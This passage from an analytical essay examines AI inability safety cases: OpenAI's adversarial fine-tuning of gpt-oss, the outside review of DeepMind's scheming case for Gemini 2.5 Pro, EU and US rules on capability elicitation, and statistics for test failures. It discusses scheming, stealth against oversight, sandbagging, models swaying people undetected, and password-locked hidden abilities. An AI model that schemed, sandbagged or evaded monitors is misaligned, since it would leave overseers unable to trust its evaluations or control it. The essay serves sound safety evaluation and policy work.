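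OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in either field. OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to biological risk, because other downloadable models already scored about as well on most of the tests. This second argument would hold even if all of those models were dangerous, so it isn't an inability argument. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that successive releases could each add little risk but together reach a dangerous level.

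OpenAI could make its case by measuring what gpt-oss did after a serious attempt to make it dangerous, without settling whether the model reasons or merely pattern-matches. Proof either way would not have changed the scores.

Critics could also object to specific parts of the work. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, for example by adding more data on debugging protocols. Wallace and colleagues concede that their data were limited, their scaffolds were simple, and further training on the biology documents they had filtered out might have helped. According to the model card, the capture-the-flag scores are probably lower bounds.

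The comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's judgment of o3. That model had beaten most virology experts at troubleshooting questions. A reviewer who thought it already gave novices dangerous help would not be reassured that gpt-oss was slightly worse.

### Choosing the data, the effort and the attacker

An evaluator repeating this kind of test first needs demonstrations, ideally from experts or a stronger model. Who produced them probably matters more than whether every answer is right. Li and colleagues found that training on wrong answers from a strong reasoning model reduced performance only a little, while Greenblatt and colleagues found that using a weak demonstrator reduced it a lot. The final test should use tasks the model hasn't practised on. OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss on easier hacking challenges and kept the professional ones for the test.

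Nobody can supply demonstrations of the whole task when the weapon is unlike any known one. The evaluator can still train the model on safe proxies for the individual steps and then use reinforcement learning on combinations of them. If the model never succeeds on a combination, it may fail to improve only because the training had nothing to reward. The evaluator should then try easier versions or give credit for partial success before concluding that the model can't learn the task.

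Training should continue until the score on separate practice tasks stops rising, and then somewhat longer. In one run described in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, accuracy apparently levelled off at 30% but reached 41% after another 2,000 training steps. The evaluator should then give the fine-tuned model the tools, scaffolds and token budget that an attacker would have. Testing the original model with many attempts is also worthwhile, because reinforcement learning can reduce the range of problems a model solves. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) warns that even a better score over many attempts doesn't prove that the trained model can still do everything it could before.

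To check the retesting procedure, the evaluator can hide a harmless ability of similar difficulty behind a password in a copy of the model, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, and ask a team that doesn't know the password to recover the ability. If the team can't, its failure to find a dangerous ability is only weak evidence that the model lacks one.

How much to spend on fine-tuning before a retest depends on who might attack. Many people could afford the cheapest methods, since Li and colleagues matched full fine-tuning while updating fewer than 5% of the model's parameters. A company or a well-funded criminal group might afford the budget that OpenAI assumed, and a state could spend far more. However, once someone publishes a more capable version of a downloadable model, a novice can use it without paying for any of the training. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published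 versions of many open models with the refusals removed. A safety case for a downloadable model should therefore assume the largest training effort that anyone might make and then share, even if the expected attacker is a novice.

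## Reviewing a published inability case from outside

Developers usually write the safety cases for their own models and have an interest in concluding that the models are safe. In April 2026, six outside reviewers led by Stephen Barrett published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals of its own.

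The reviewers objected that Google DeepMind drew a conclusion about abilities the model lacked from tests that observed what it did. Google DeepMind did not claim that the model merely pattern-matches, but such a claim might seem to supply what was missing, since it is about how the model works.

### The argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the case in May 2025, in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*. It has two branches:

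1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled person.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out facts about its own deployment and use them. Stealth is its ability to reason about oversight and get around it. (A later version of the paper sets the bar for stealth at the 95th percentile of human ability.) If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it.

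For the first branch, Phuong and colleagues drew on earlier research and on threat models covering sabotage of code, research and decisions. They also argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be about as skilled as those employees to succeed.

For the second branch, Phuong and colleagues used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests measure whether a model can pursue a hidden goal without arousing suspicion. Most of the awareness tests measure whether it detects and acts on a problem in its own set-up that is stopping it from finishing a task. They concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short on both.

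The reviewers gave the case a good deal of credit. It avoids the harder problem of proving that the model has the intended goals. It also does more than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model, because Google DeepMind laid out the argument explicitly, listed some of its defeaters and released the tests for others to use.

### Finding out what the case covers

The review took about four person-months, with each reviewer working roughly one day a week for three months. The reviewers followed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop. Each first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, to avoid groupthink.

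The reviewers then tried to establish the scope of the case. This was hard because the top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but most of the paper is about scheming in particular. Google DeepMind had clarified the claim before the review began, and the reviewers understood that it had chosen the broad wording on purpose because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed.

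The case also didn't define severe harm. The reviewers supplied their own definition, drawing on a New York law and a British government risk scale. They counted a single incident as severe if it cost more than $1 billion, killed more than 100 people or caused thousands of casualties. It was also unclear who would use the model, because "internal deployment" could mean Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

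Google DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months. The reviewers pointed out that the company would be working during that time to improve its models' planning, creativity and understanding of other people's beliefs. These abilities make a model more useful but can also make it better at stealth.

The reviewers next described the system itself, which Google DeepMind had mostly treated as a model with people overseeing it. They listed eleven components, including the scaffold, memory, tools, monitors and the people who can intervene, and judged that the tests covered only the language model. That may be slightly harsh, since Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the company used scaffolds when it repeated the tests on a newer model. But a test scaffold may differ from the software that employees use. If a model's instructions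 or memory already state where it is deployed, it doesn't need to be good at working that out.

The reviewers then listed ways in which this larger system could cause severe harm. In some, a misaligned model weakens safety systems and a more capable successor takes advantage. Others involve no scheming. Staff might rely on AI so heavily that they stop understanding the software they are responsible for, or an employee might give a model too much access by mistake. The reviewers worked through three examples of such mistakes and found them all moderately plausible without additional safeguards. Stealth and situational awareness would help the model do harm in these examples, but neither was necessary.

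Other developers' cases may start from a list like this. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about a different case, describes starting with nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm and trying to rule out each one.

### Two accidents that needed no stealth

The reviewers tested the first branch by looking for severe harm that people had caused without exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

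In both cases, a bad change got past ordinary controls and reached a system that could do a lot of damage, without anyone having to hide anything. This contradicts Google DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. If people can do this much damage by accident, a misaligned model with similar access might not need the stealth of a highly skilled person.

CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. A defender of the case could also object that both were accidents, and that deliberate sabotage might require more concealment, especially if it has to be repeated. And Google DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, which a costly computer outage might not be. These replies are reasonable, but they would require a narrower premise than the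 case's. The reviewers found little support for the original premise beyond a short paragraph comparing models to employees.

The premise also makes this an unusual inability argument. Inability arguments aren't supposed to rely on safeguards, but the stealth the model needs here depends on how well people monitor it, and without effective monitoring it would need none. One of the reviewers' doubts on first reading was that this might really be a control argument, but they didn't have time to develop it.

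### Weighing the test results

Two reviewers checked the logic of every step, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already noted. For example, a model can act faster than the people overseeing it, and the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. Google DeepMind expected the case to hold in the near future anyway, but didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable.

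The reviewers also wanted the second branch to show that the model lacked both abilities. A model with only one might still cause harm if its environment made up for the missing one, for example by supplying information about the deployment. Google DeepMind had tested both abilities, so this change wouldn't require a new kind of evidence, but strong evidence that the model lacked one ability would no longer compensate for weak evidence that it lacked the other.

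To weigh the results, the reviewers asked whether they would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. They gave their judgments in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective:

| Claim | Support for stealth | Support for situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are a good measure of the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
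| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

Nine of the eleven awareness tests had the same basic design, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could fail them because it used tools badly or gave up too soon, even if it understood its situation. Most of the tests also took place in a single session, while a deployed model with a memory might learn about its surroundings gradually.

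Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim. The reviewers thought two others were weak evidence against it. In one of these, which measured influence over people's decisions, models swayed people without being detected 35% to 56% of the time.

### Observed behaviour and internal ability

The reviewers finished by writing counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case hasn't established its conclusion. A counter-case doesn't have to show that harm will occur. In one, the reviewers challenged the safety case's reliance on human oversight, which Google DeepMind had described only in general terms. In another, they argued that tests of a model aren't enough without checks on the company itself, such as how it controls later changes to the model.

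The remaining counter-case concerned the tests and included the objection about internal abilities. A model that fails an awareness test may lack awareness, or it may be aware and not act on it, and the score is the same either way. The reviewers noted that Google DeepMind had not looked inside the model or used techniques designed to bring out hidden abilities.

A model might fail to act because it is sandbagging, which is particularly hard to rule out here because a model would use situational awareness and stealth to sandbag. Google looked for sandbagging in Gemini 3 Pro by running automated checks and having people read transcripts. It found several transcripts in which the model recognised that its environment was artificial, but none in which it underperformed on purpose. This is some reassurance, although people reading transcripts could miss sandbagging that the model didn't mention.

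The objection is good, but it may make the problem sound more mysterious than it is. A safety case has to establish what the model could do in the conditions it might meet, not everything about its internals. An ability that wouldn't affect the model's behaviour in any of those conditions is harmless. The developer therefore needs to infer from the model's behaviour in tests how it would behave in the other conditions it might meet. Fine-tuning and better scaffolds can narrow that gap without settling what is going on inside the model.

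They can't close it completely. The reviewers say that safety-critical industries typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing alone. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at its tests. Even 50 failures in 50 independent attempts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of nearly 6%. Showing that the rate was below one in a billion would take about three billion attempts without a success. (Succeeding on a test isn't a disaster, so a test success rate and an industrial failure rate aren't directly comparable, but the difference in scale is enormous.)

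### Adding a pattern-matching premise

Suppose Google DeepMind had added the premise that Gemini 2.5 Pro merely pattern-matches. The premise would fit most naturally into the second branch, because Phuong and colleagues describe their tests as measuring "reasoning capabilities" that a model needs for scheming. If the model can't reason, it should lack those capabilities even in situations nobody tested.

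This would close the gap if the premise were well supported. But the developer would have to support it with more tests that the model fails, which raise the same objection, or with studies of the model's internals, which can't yet show that a mechanism is absent. The new premise is also broader than the claim it is meant to support, so a developer who can't show that a model lacks stealth is unlikely to find it easier to show that it lacks reasoning altogether.

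The premise would also bring defeaters that the original case didn't have, including one from the company's own documents. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes the model as part of a series of "reasoning models". Google could reply that this is just the usual name for this type of model. But it went further in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, where it concluded that the model's chain of thought "accurately reflects its reasoning" on tasks that require reasoning. It would be awkward for a company to argue that a model doesn't reason if it also wants to monitor the model by reading its chain of thought.

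The model's successes would be a bigger problem. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges. The premise would be false of that model if it solved them by reasoning. If it solved them by pattern-matching, pattern-matching is enough for some of the tasks that Google DeepMind chose as signs of a dangerous ability, and the developer would need another reason to think it wasn't enough for the rest. The training data presumably include a lot of fiction and research about AI systems deceiving people, so a pattern-matcher would have many examples to match.

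The premise doesn't fix the first branch either, since a faulty update like CrowdStrike's involves no reasoning. The reviewers warn that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm even without misalignment. The premise might weaken the case here, because a model that only matches patterns should be more likely to make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. A developer who used the premise to rule out scheming would therefore give reviewers another reason to worry about accidents.

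Any support for the premise could also go out of date quickly, since developers are trying to make their models better at reasoning. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026, 16 months after the case appeared, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being.

A narrower claim about the model's internals would be more useful. For example, researchers might find that a model never uses a certain kind of information about its deployment, even after fine-tuning on tasks that require it. This would strengthen the case that the model lacks situational awareness. The developer could cite the finding directly, and adding that the model merely pattern-matches wouldn't strengthen the case further.

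### The limits of the review and what Google did next

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. Its only contact with the reviewers was the early clarification and a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers therefore couldn't tell whether missing documents, such as a hazard log, didn't exist or were unpublished. They worked from the published results and didn't retest the model.

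They also judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, though it may have been a research exercise. Google's model card cited it, but the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". If the case was only research, its lack of numerical risk targets is hardly a serious fault. Either way, the narrowness of the tests limits what anyone can conclude from them.

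The reviewers attribute the gaps to the state of the field and don't single out Google DeepMind. Feakins also compares AI safety cases with established safety practice and finds significant limitations in the field's approach.

The inability argument has since become harder to dismiss as research, because Google now uses it to support decisions about real models. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) made stealth and situational awareness a formal threshold. Google considers a model acceptable if it is below all the framework's thresholds, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. A newsletter article, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new threshold's definition vague and says it isn't clear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

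Google has also begun to publish evidence about how its models tend to behave, which the original case left out. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an alignment assessment and a broader assessment of the risk of losing control, with a section on its key assumptions. Separately, *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios. Such a low rate could help a developer argue that a model is trustworthy, but it can't show that the model is unable to scheme.

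## What laws and company policies require now

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could not make the company answer their questions. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has had that power over developers that offer the most capable models in Europe. The current rules don't seem to have been written with pattern-matching in mind, so whether a developer can rely on the claim that a model merely pattern-matches depends on what the rules require of evidence in general. The EU sets out its requirements in detail, while American law leaves most of the detail to the companies.

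### Duties under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can meet the extra duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, of which the relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Developers that haven't signed can comply in other ways, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission also draws on the Code when it judges those alternatives.

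Signatories have to test their models with elicitation that is at least "state-of-the-art". They must minimise the risk that testers fail to bring out an ability or that the model deceives the testers, for example by sandbagging. Listed methods include adjusting the computation available during the test, improving prompts, scaffolds and tools, and fine-tuning. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the risk scenario and give the model the kind of scaffolds and tools it will have in use. Retests using largely the same methods overturned apparent limits on models' ability to complete hacking exercises and solve the Tower of Hanoi.

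Signatories must also give evaluators adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They must provide enough computation for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. The Commission suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

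Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one that has already been through the process or the developer searched early and found no suitable evaluators. A developer that finds none must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Signatories also have to define risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer must leave a safety margin, so a score just below the next tier isn't enough. The margin has to allow for uncertainties such as weak elicitation, improvements after the test, and how accurate similar assessments have been.

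The Commission doesn't say how large the margin should be. Suppose a tier starts at 40% on a set of hacking exercises and a model scores 20% with a budget of 2 million tokens. The model in AISI's example gained 25 percentage points from a larger token budget alone, and the same gain would put this model above the threshold. Past accuracy is also a problem for a developer who relies on the claim that a model merely pattern-matches, since the low scores Chollet reported on ARC-AGI-3 were out of date about six months later.

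The developer then explains its reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report. It has to justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, describe how it elicited the model's abilities, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If further training, new tools or more computation materially change what the model can do, the developer has to update the report.

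### When a less advanced method is enough

All this is expensive, so a developer might look for an exception in the chapter's first recital (the recitals are introductory clauses that explain the chapter's principles). In that recital, signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out with a less advanced process".

An argument from how a system works could occasionally meet this standard. For example, a developer could argue that GPT-2 doesn't pose a risk that depends on processing audio, because it processes only text. The developer would still have to consider the possibility of someone adding speech-to-text software, because another recital covers software into which people might integrate the model.

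To rest a safety case on the claim that a model merely pattern-matches, the developer would need conclusive support for both that claim and the premise that such a model is safe. The developer is far from having it for either.

The recital is also a weak basis for skipping tests, because recitals guide the interpretation of the Code but don't set out its duties. The duty to elicit a model's abilities is in an appendix, which contains no exception for developers who think they know why their model will fail.

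A developer who claims in a safety case that a model merely pattern-matches might also have to assess the risk of accidents, because the European Commission lists "lack of performance reliability" as a potential source of systemic risk.

A better option for a developer with a fairly weak model is to compare it with a "safe reference model", such as one whose risks the developer has already assessed and found acceptable. If the new model scores no higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, and the developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators and has fewer reporting duties. The comparison uses measured abilities, so it works whether or not either model reasons.

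### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now check whether developers meet these duties. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also commission independent evaluations, with access to source code, according to Lawfare. If a developer submitted a pattern-matching argument in place of test results, the AI Office could therefore arrange the tests itself.

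A panel of 60 independent experts supports this work, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, had found the AI Office very cooperative before then, and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be ready.

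GovAI finds that developers still have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks, and that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make their results hard to compare. A company and the AI Office could also disagree about what counts as state-of-the-art elicitation. But a developer that did no elicitation because it believed its model merely pattern-matches would have difficulty defending that choice under any reading of the term.

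### State laws and federal proposals

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment and explain how far they involved outside evaluators. The law leaves the method to the developer, with no minimum standard for elicitation and no required safety margin.

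The disclosure rules would therefore allow a developer to state in its framework that it relies on a pattern-matching argument. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer who had seen the model pass tests for dangerous capabilities would struggle to use this exemption, but one who had never run the tests might have a better chance, which could discourage testing.

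New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law, though developers must report safety incidents faster and can face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also lets developers decide how strong their evidence of a model's inability must be.

Companies have begun to write separate documents for these laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code. In it, the company notes that its older internal policy doesn't depend on the legal thresholds for training computation. That policy could therefore cover a model that is too small for the legal rules.

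Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it wouldn't settle what a developer has to show to establish inability.
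- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. How much evidence that takes would depend largely on what the regulator accepts.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models. Liability would give developers a reason to want good evidence, but it wouldn't define what good evidence is.

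Under any of these proposals, a regulator that took elicitation seriously would probably reject an unsupported claim that a model merely pattern-matches, but a less careful regulator might accept it.

### Elicitation in company policies

Because American law leaves so much to developers, their own policies matter a great deal. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found provisions on elicitation in seven of the twelve policies it compared, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies have since revised some of these policies. A policy with such a provision can still be weak overall. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and none received more than 35% overall.

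OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most specific commitments of the three leading companies' policies. OpenAI tests a model at its highest settings, with the best available scaffolds, in a version that almost never refuses. It adds fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights, as it did with gpt-oss. Because elicitation methods keep improving, OpenAI treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If a model may be sandbagging, the company plans to use elicitation that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

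A developer who explains a low score by saying that the model merely pattern-matches is treating the score as an upper limit on the model's ability, which conflicts with OpenAI's approach. However, the same policy lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI might make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and OpenAI could offer a pattern-matching argument in support. Its advisers would still have to assess how well the evidence supports the claim for that deployment.

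Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has become less specific about elicitation. The original 2023 policy set a figure for how much computation to spend on it. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced such figures with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers, and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each danger threshold. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the current version mentions elicitation only in its list of past changes.

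Anthropic may still elicit its models' abilities thoroughly, but outsiders can no longer point to a rule that requires it. A written rule is useful because even careful companies make mistakes. In 2024, Anthropic admitted in its public record of changes to the policy that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low (Anthropic, 2026).

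In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" at each danger threshold that their models won't lead to catastrophe. When AI sabotage first becomes plausible, the argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to need a combination of measures, such as monitoring, restrictions, tests of whether the model could sabotage its developer unnoticed, and evidence that it isn't inclined to.

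Anthropic therefore accepts an inability argument at an early stage, and a developer might try to base one on pattern-matching. Whether that argument counted as strong would be a matter of judgment. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following them on its own. It requires outside review of its own risk reports only when a report covers models above its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps govern the company asks for a review.

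Google's policy also depends heavily on the company's own judgment. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google said it tried to test models with suitable scaffolds and other additions to approximate the systems people would build with those models. The April 2026 version added tracked capability levels alongside the existing critical ones. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this change but criticises the framework for providing little external accountability.

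### When a company cannot rule out a capability

Tests often leave a developer unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. Under the EU Code, the developer can proceed only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable, so unresolved doubt counts against releasing the model. The company policies are less clear about how to treat such doubt.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can conclude that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or recommend more research. If automated tests come out below their warning levels, the group may decide that no further action is needed. Anthropic's current policy has no general rule for doubtful cases, although its threshold for sabotage applies as soon as the harm is plausible. Google accepts any model below all its thresholds, so a lot depends on how it decides whether a model has reached one.

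Companies have increasingly responded to doubt about their models' capabilities by adding safeguards. They began doing so while their main argument for safety was still that the models lacked dangerous capabilities. In the February 2025 system card for its deep research tool, OpenAI predicted that its models would soon be able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In its April 2025 policy, OpenAI wrote that "our models' own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, and that this would soon change.

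Anthropic reached that point in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for biological and other weapons. It had not established that the model crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. A developer who argued at that stage that the model merely pattern-matches would have been relying on a general theory to answer a question that Anthropic's tests had left open.

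Hacking followed a similar course. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach its "High" threshold for cybersecurity. This reverses the usual burden of proof in an inability argument, because the company prepares safeguards before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous.

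By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models could automate AI research to a dangerous degree. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but called such judgments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage so that its case did not depend on that judgment alone.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear. After the model succeeded on AISI's 32-step network attack, nobody could credibly have justified releasing it by claiming that it couldn't hack.

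OpenAI faced the same problem at a higher threshold in August. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all agentic uses of the model for risky actions, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it.

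Under the 2025 policy, OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the company had concluded only that Astra might be Critical, and the policy was less definite about that case. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its original framework, largely written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. As of that report, OpenAI had not said when its largest reinforcement learning run would resume.

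Leading companies still use inability arguments for some of the abilities that are hardest to test, as Anthropic does for novel biological weapons and Google does for scheming. Direct evidence is scarce in these areas, which makes a pattern-matching claim most tempting there but also harder to check.

### Access for outside evaluators

Outsiders can check a company's judgment much better if they can work with the model and the people who built it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential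 information and ask them to delay publication.

Under the EU Code, developers that want independent evaluators to follow a disclosure procedure when studying a model after its release can't normally use that procedure to delay publication for more than 30 business days. The AI Office is also considering how evaluators should work inside companies, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on the subject.

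Embedded evaluators could test a pattern-matching claim in ways that the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case could not. If their agreement allows it, embedded evaluators can fine-tune the model, give it a larger token budget and read its failed attempts. They can also ask the developer's staff which results the company left out of its safety case.

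## Deciding how much evidence is enough

Neither the EU Code of Practice nor American law specifies how much evidence of inability is enough, so a regulator or company that wants to judge cases consistently needs its own standard. That standard must set how many failed attempts are enough, how much a failed test should count, and how much more evidence to demand when the possible harm is worse. The thresholds and worked examples here are only illustrative.

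### What a run of failures shows

Suppose a model fails a task in all of *n* independent attempts. Its true success rate *p* could still be above zero, because a model with that rate fails every time with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest success rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is roughly

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, the success rate could still be about 1% after 300 failures in a row. An attacker would then have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

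An evaluator can also base the number of test attempts on how many attempts an attacker can afford. If the attacker can afford 100 and the regulator will accept at most a 5% chance that any of them succeeds, the success rate has to be below about 0.05%. To show this, the evaluator needs about 6,000 attempts without a success. The Decoder gave a price of $85 for a long attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 6,000 would cost about $510,000.

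Testing an attack in stages can take far fewer attempts than testing it from start to finish. Suppose an attack has four stages, and the evaluator starts the model at each one with the earlier stages already done. If the model fails all 30 attempts at each stage, the evaluator can be 95% confident that all four success rates are below about 14%. Multiplying these four limits gives an upper limit of about 0.04% for the whole attack, from 120 attempts.

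This shortcut fails if the attacker can save their progress and retry a stage. If each attempt at a stage succeeds 14% of the time, 20 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. People who attack software can often practise on a private copy of the target, so an evaluator should multiply the rates only where a failed stage ends the attack.

The attempts also have to be independent. If an evaluator runs 10 exercises 30 times each and the model fails any given exercise for the same reason every time, the 300 failures are evidence about only 10 exercises. The model could still solve up to 26% of similar ones.

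### How much a failed test should count

The rule of three limits what a model can do in the set-up that the evaluator used. It doesn't help with the worry that a better set-up would bring out more. For that, a reviewer can use a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is if the model is unable and if it is able:

odds of inability after the test = odds before × P(fails | unable) / P(fails | able)

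A model unable to do the task nearly always fails, so how strongly a failure supports inability depends mainly on how often an able model would also fail. If an able model would fail half the time because it was poorly elicited, a failure only doubles the odds of inability. If an able model would fail 5% of the time, a failure multiplies those odds by 20. A reviewer who started at even odds would be 67% confident of inability after a failure on the weaker test and 95% after a failure on the stronger one.

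Repeating a weak test adds little evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for combining evidence, in which a second result counts most if, given the first, it would be surprising unless the claim were true. Suppose a model fails a test that used a poor scaffold, and a reviewer is then 67% confident that it lacks the ability. An able model that failed once would probably fail again with the same scaffold, perhaps 95% of the time, so a second failure raises the reviewer's confidence only to 68%. If fine-tuning would reveal the ability in 90% of able models that failed the first test, a failure after fine-tuning instead raises it from 67% to 95%.

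The same calculation shows why pattern-matching is usually weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose 80% of models that can't carry out a certain cyberattack lose accuracy on reworded mathematics problems, and so do 60% of models that can. A drop in accuracy then multiplies the odds that a model can't carry out the attack by only about 1.3.

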